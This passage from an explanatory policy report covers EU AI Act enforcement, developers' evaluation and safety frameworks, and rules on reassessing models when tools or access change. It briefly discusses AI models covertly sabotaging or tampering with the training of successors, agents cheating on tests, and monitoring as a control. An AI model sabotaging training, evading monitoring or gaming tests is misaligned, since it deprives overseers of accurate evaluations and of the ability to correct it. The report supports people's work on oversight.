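Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The leading models of late 2026 are all too new for that extension.

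Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

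In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. Their concern is fair, particularly about elicitation, because an official who sees only a low score can't tell whether a poor scaffold caused it. The Commission had limited means to investigate when enforcement began, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

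### What the developers' own frameworks add

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the code's elicitation rules with what eight developers had reported about their tests. The table covers the three developers that had reported anything.

| | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
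|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | Hacking and weapons tests | Yes, in unnamed tests | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Repeated attempts | 5 on some virology tasks | 12 on some hacking tasks | 10 to 50 on hacking tasks, 50 on deception tests |
| Version with refusals removed | Weapons tests | Yes, in unnamed tests | Not listed |

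The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all read "Not Mentioned", which describes what these companies published and not necessarily what they did. The comparison also records which methods a developer used but not how well it used them. A developer that tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent could have been listed as using scaffolds even though it missed almost half of what the model could do in Claude Code.

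Anthropic and OpenAI also took tools into account when they assessed newer models, such as Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

The companies have promised less about retesting models when tools or scaffolds improve. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' written policies. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, on whether their policies account for improvements made after training, such as better scaffolds and fine-tuning. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less. Microsoft had promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for fine-tuning and tooling. OpenAI did much better on its choice of elicitation methods, scoring 90% for describing several strategies in detail.

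The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and Anthropic's scores are already out of date. Anthropic scored 100% for evaluation frequency because its policy set intervals by both time and computing power, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies more on published reports that assess whether the overall risk is justified. Anthropic writes there that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

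One threshold in Anthropic's new policy depends on how a model is deployed, while those for weapons and automated research depend mainly on what the model can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. The same model could therefore meet the threshold in one setting but not in another. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors.

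For models above the access threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage. This could involve restricting what the systems can reach, reviewing their code and monitoring them. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and writes that it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. It does commit to describing its models, monitoring and overall level of risk in its reports.

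### Wider access inside the company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that takes place before the company deploys a model internally. It also argues that some kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of a model than through Anthropic's own use. This is plausible, because an agent inside the company may have access to training systems that customers' agents can't reach.

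Internal use matters more if a company doesn't release its models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Such a pause doesn't by itself prevent staff from using a model or connecting it to more of the company's systems.

The EU's code largely lets providers decide when to test a model before release. A provider must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Before then, it must run lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", which it can define by time, computing power, user access or affordances, among other things. A provider could therefore choose to test before each expansion of internal access, or instead whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power.

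METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes a stricter policy. Its imaginary developer runs new tests before giving a model new tools, letting new teams use it or relying on it for significant internal operations. It also tests after every doubling of effective computing power. METR offers this as an example of how to write a framework and doesn't claim that following it would make the risk acceptable.

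California's law SB-53 gives such promises some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that large developers must publish a framework that also covers internal deployment, and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. But a company can't be fined under this rule for failing to retest after adding tools if its framework never promised to do so. By itself, this penalty therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

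None of this shows how large a safety margin the three developers use. The December 2025 scoring found that no company had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it tied its security levels to particular threats. OpenAI scored 25%.

### Guidance from the US and Singapore

A common testing standard could make results from different configurations easier to compare. The US standards agency, NIST, took a step towards one with a draft known as AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for evaluating language models and agents, and NIST invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

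In separate advice on agents that cheat in tests, NIST suggests standardising each benchmark's rules on "agent affordances and restrictions". Testers would then know, for example, whether an agent may search the web for the answer. This would remove some of the confusion in studies like Starace's, where scaffolds came with different tools. Using a fixed set of tools makes models easier to compare, but customers' tools differ, so a good benchmark score would still not show whether one company's agent is safe.

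NAAIMES (2026) is a best-practice guide from an international group of government testing bodies. It excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes, and refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR.

Singapore has paid more attention to the organisations that use agents. Its national framework for agentic AI refers them to the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which lists different controls depending on what an agent's tools let it do. However, these controls are only examples, so they help companies that have already decided to assess their agents.

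### Who has to reassess after a change

Under the code, a provider must update its assessment if it has good reason to think that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples include "access to additional tools", more computing power when the model runs, and changes in how people build the model into their products. If the provider deliberately makes such a change to a model it sells, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the change. This is the strongest rule about tools in any of these documents, but it applies only when the new tool materially affects large-scale risks.

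Further training can also change who has duties. Under guidelines that METR quotes, anything the original provider does to a model after its initial large training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duty to assess it continues. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission has explained how duties may shift when another company modifies or fine-tunes a model. A customer who only connects a tool hasn't retrained the model, so they would ordinarily have duties only for the system.

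The table shows how the EU's rules apply to four changes, assuming that the developer has signed the code and that the office agent isn't high-risk.

| Change | Who has to reassess |
|---|---|
| The developer adds a tool to a model it already sells | The developer, before release, if the tool undermines its case for accepting the risk |
| The developer gives an unreleased model wider access inside the company | The developer, if it has chosen wider access as a trigger for testing, or if it has reason to doubt an assessment it has already made |
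| The office manager connects a payment tool to her agent | Nobody, in most cases |
| A colleague saves a deployment key where the agent can read it | Nobody |

In the third case, the developer might have to act if it learned that thousands of customers had connected payment tools and that this had created a large-scale risk. One hotel-booking company's agent wouldn't be enough, because the code covers systemic risks and the worst outcome here is that one company loses its bookings. The manager may have duties under other laws, such as data protection law, but the AI Act wouldn't require her to reassess what the agent can access.

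The fourth change most resembles what happened at PocketOS. The AI Act would not require a European company in the same position to search its files for stray credentials before letting an agent read them.
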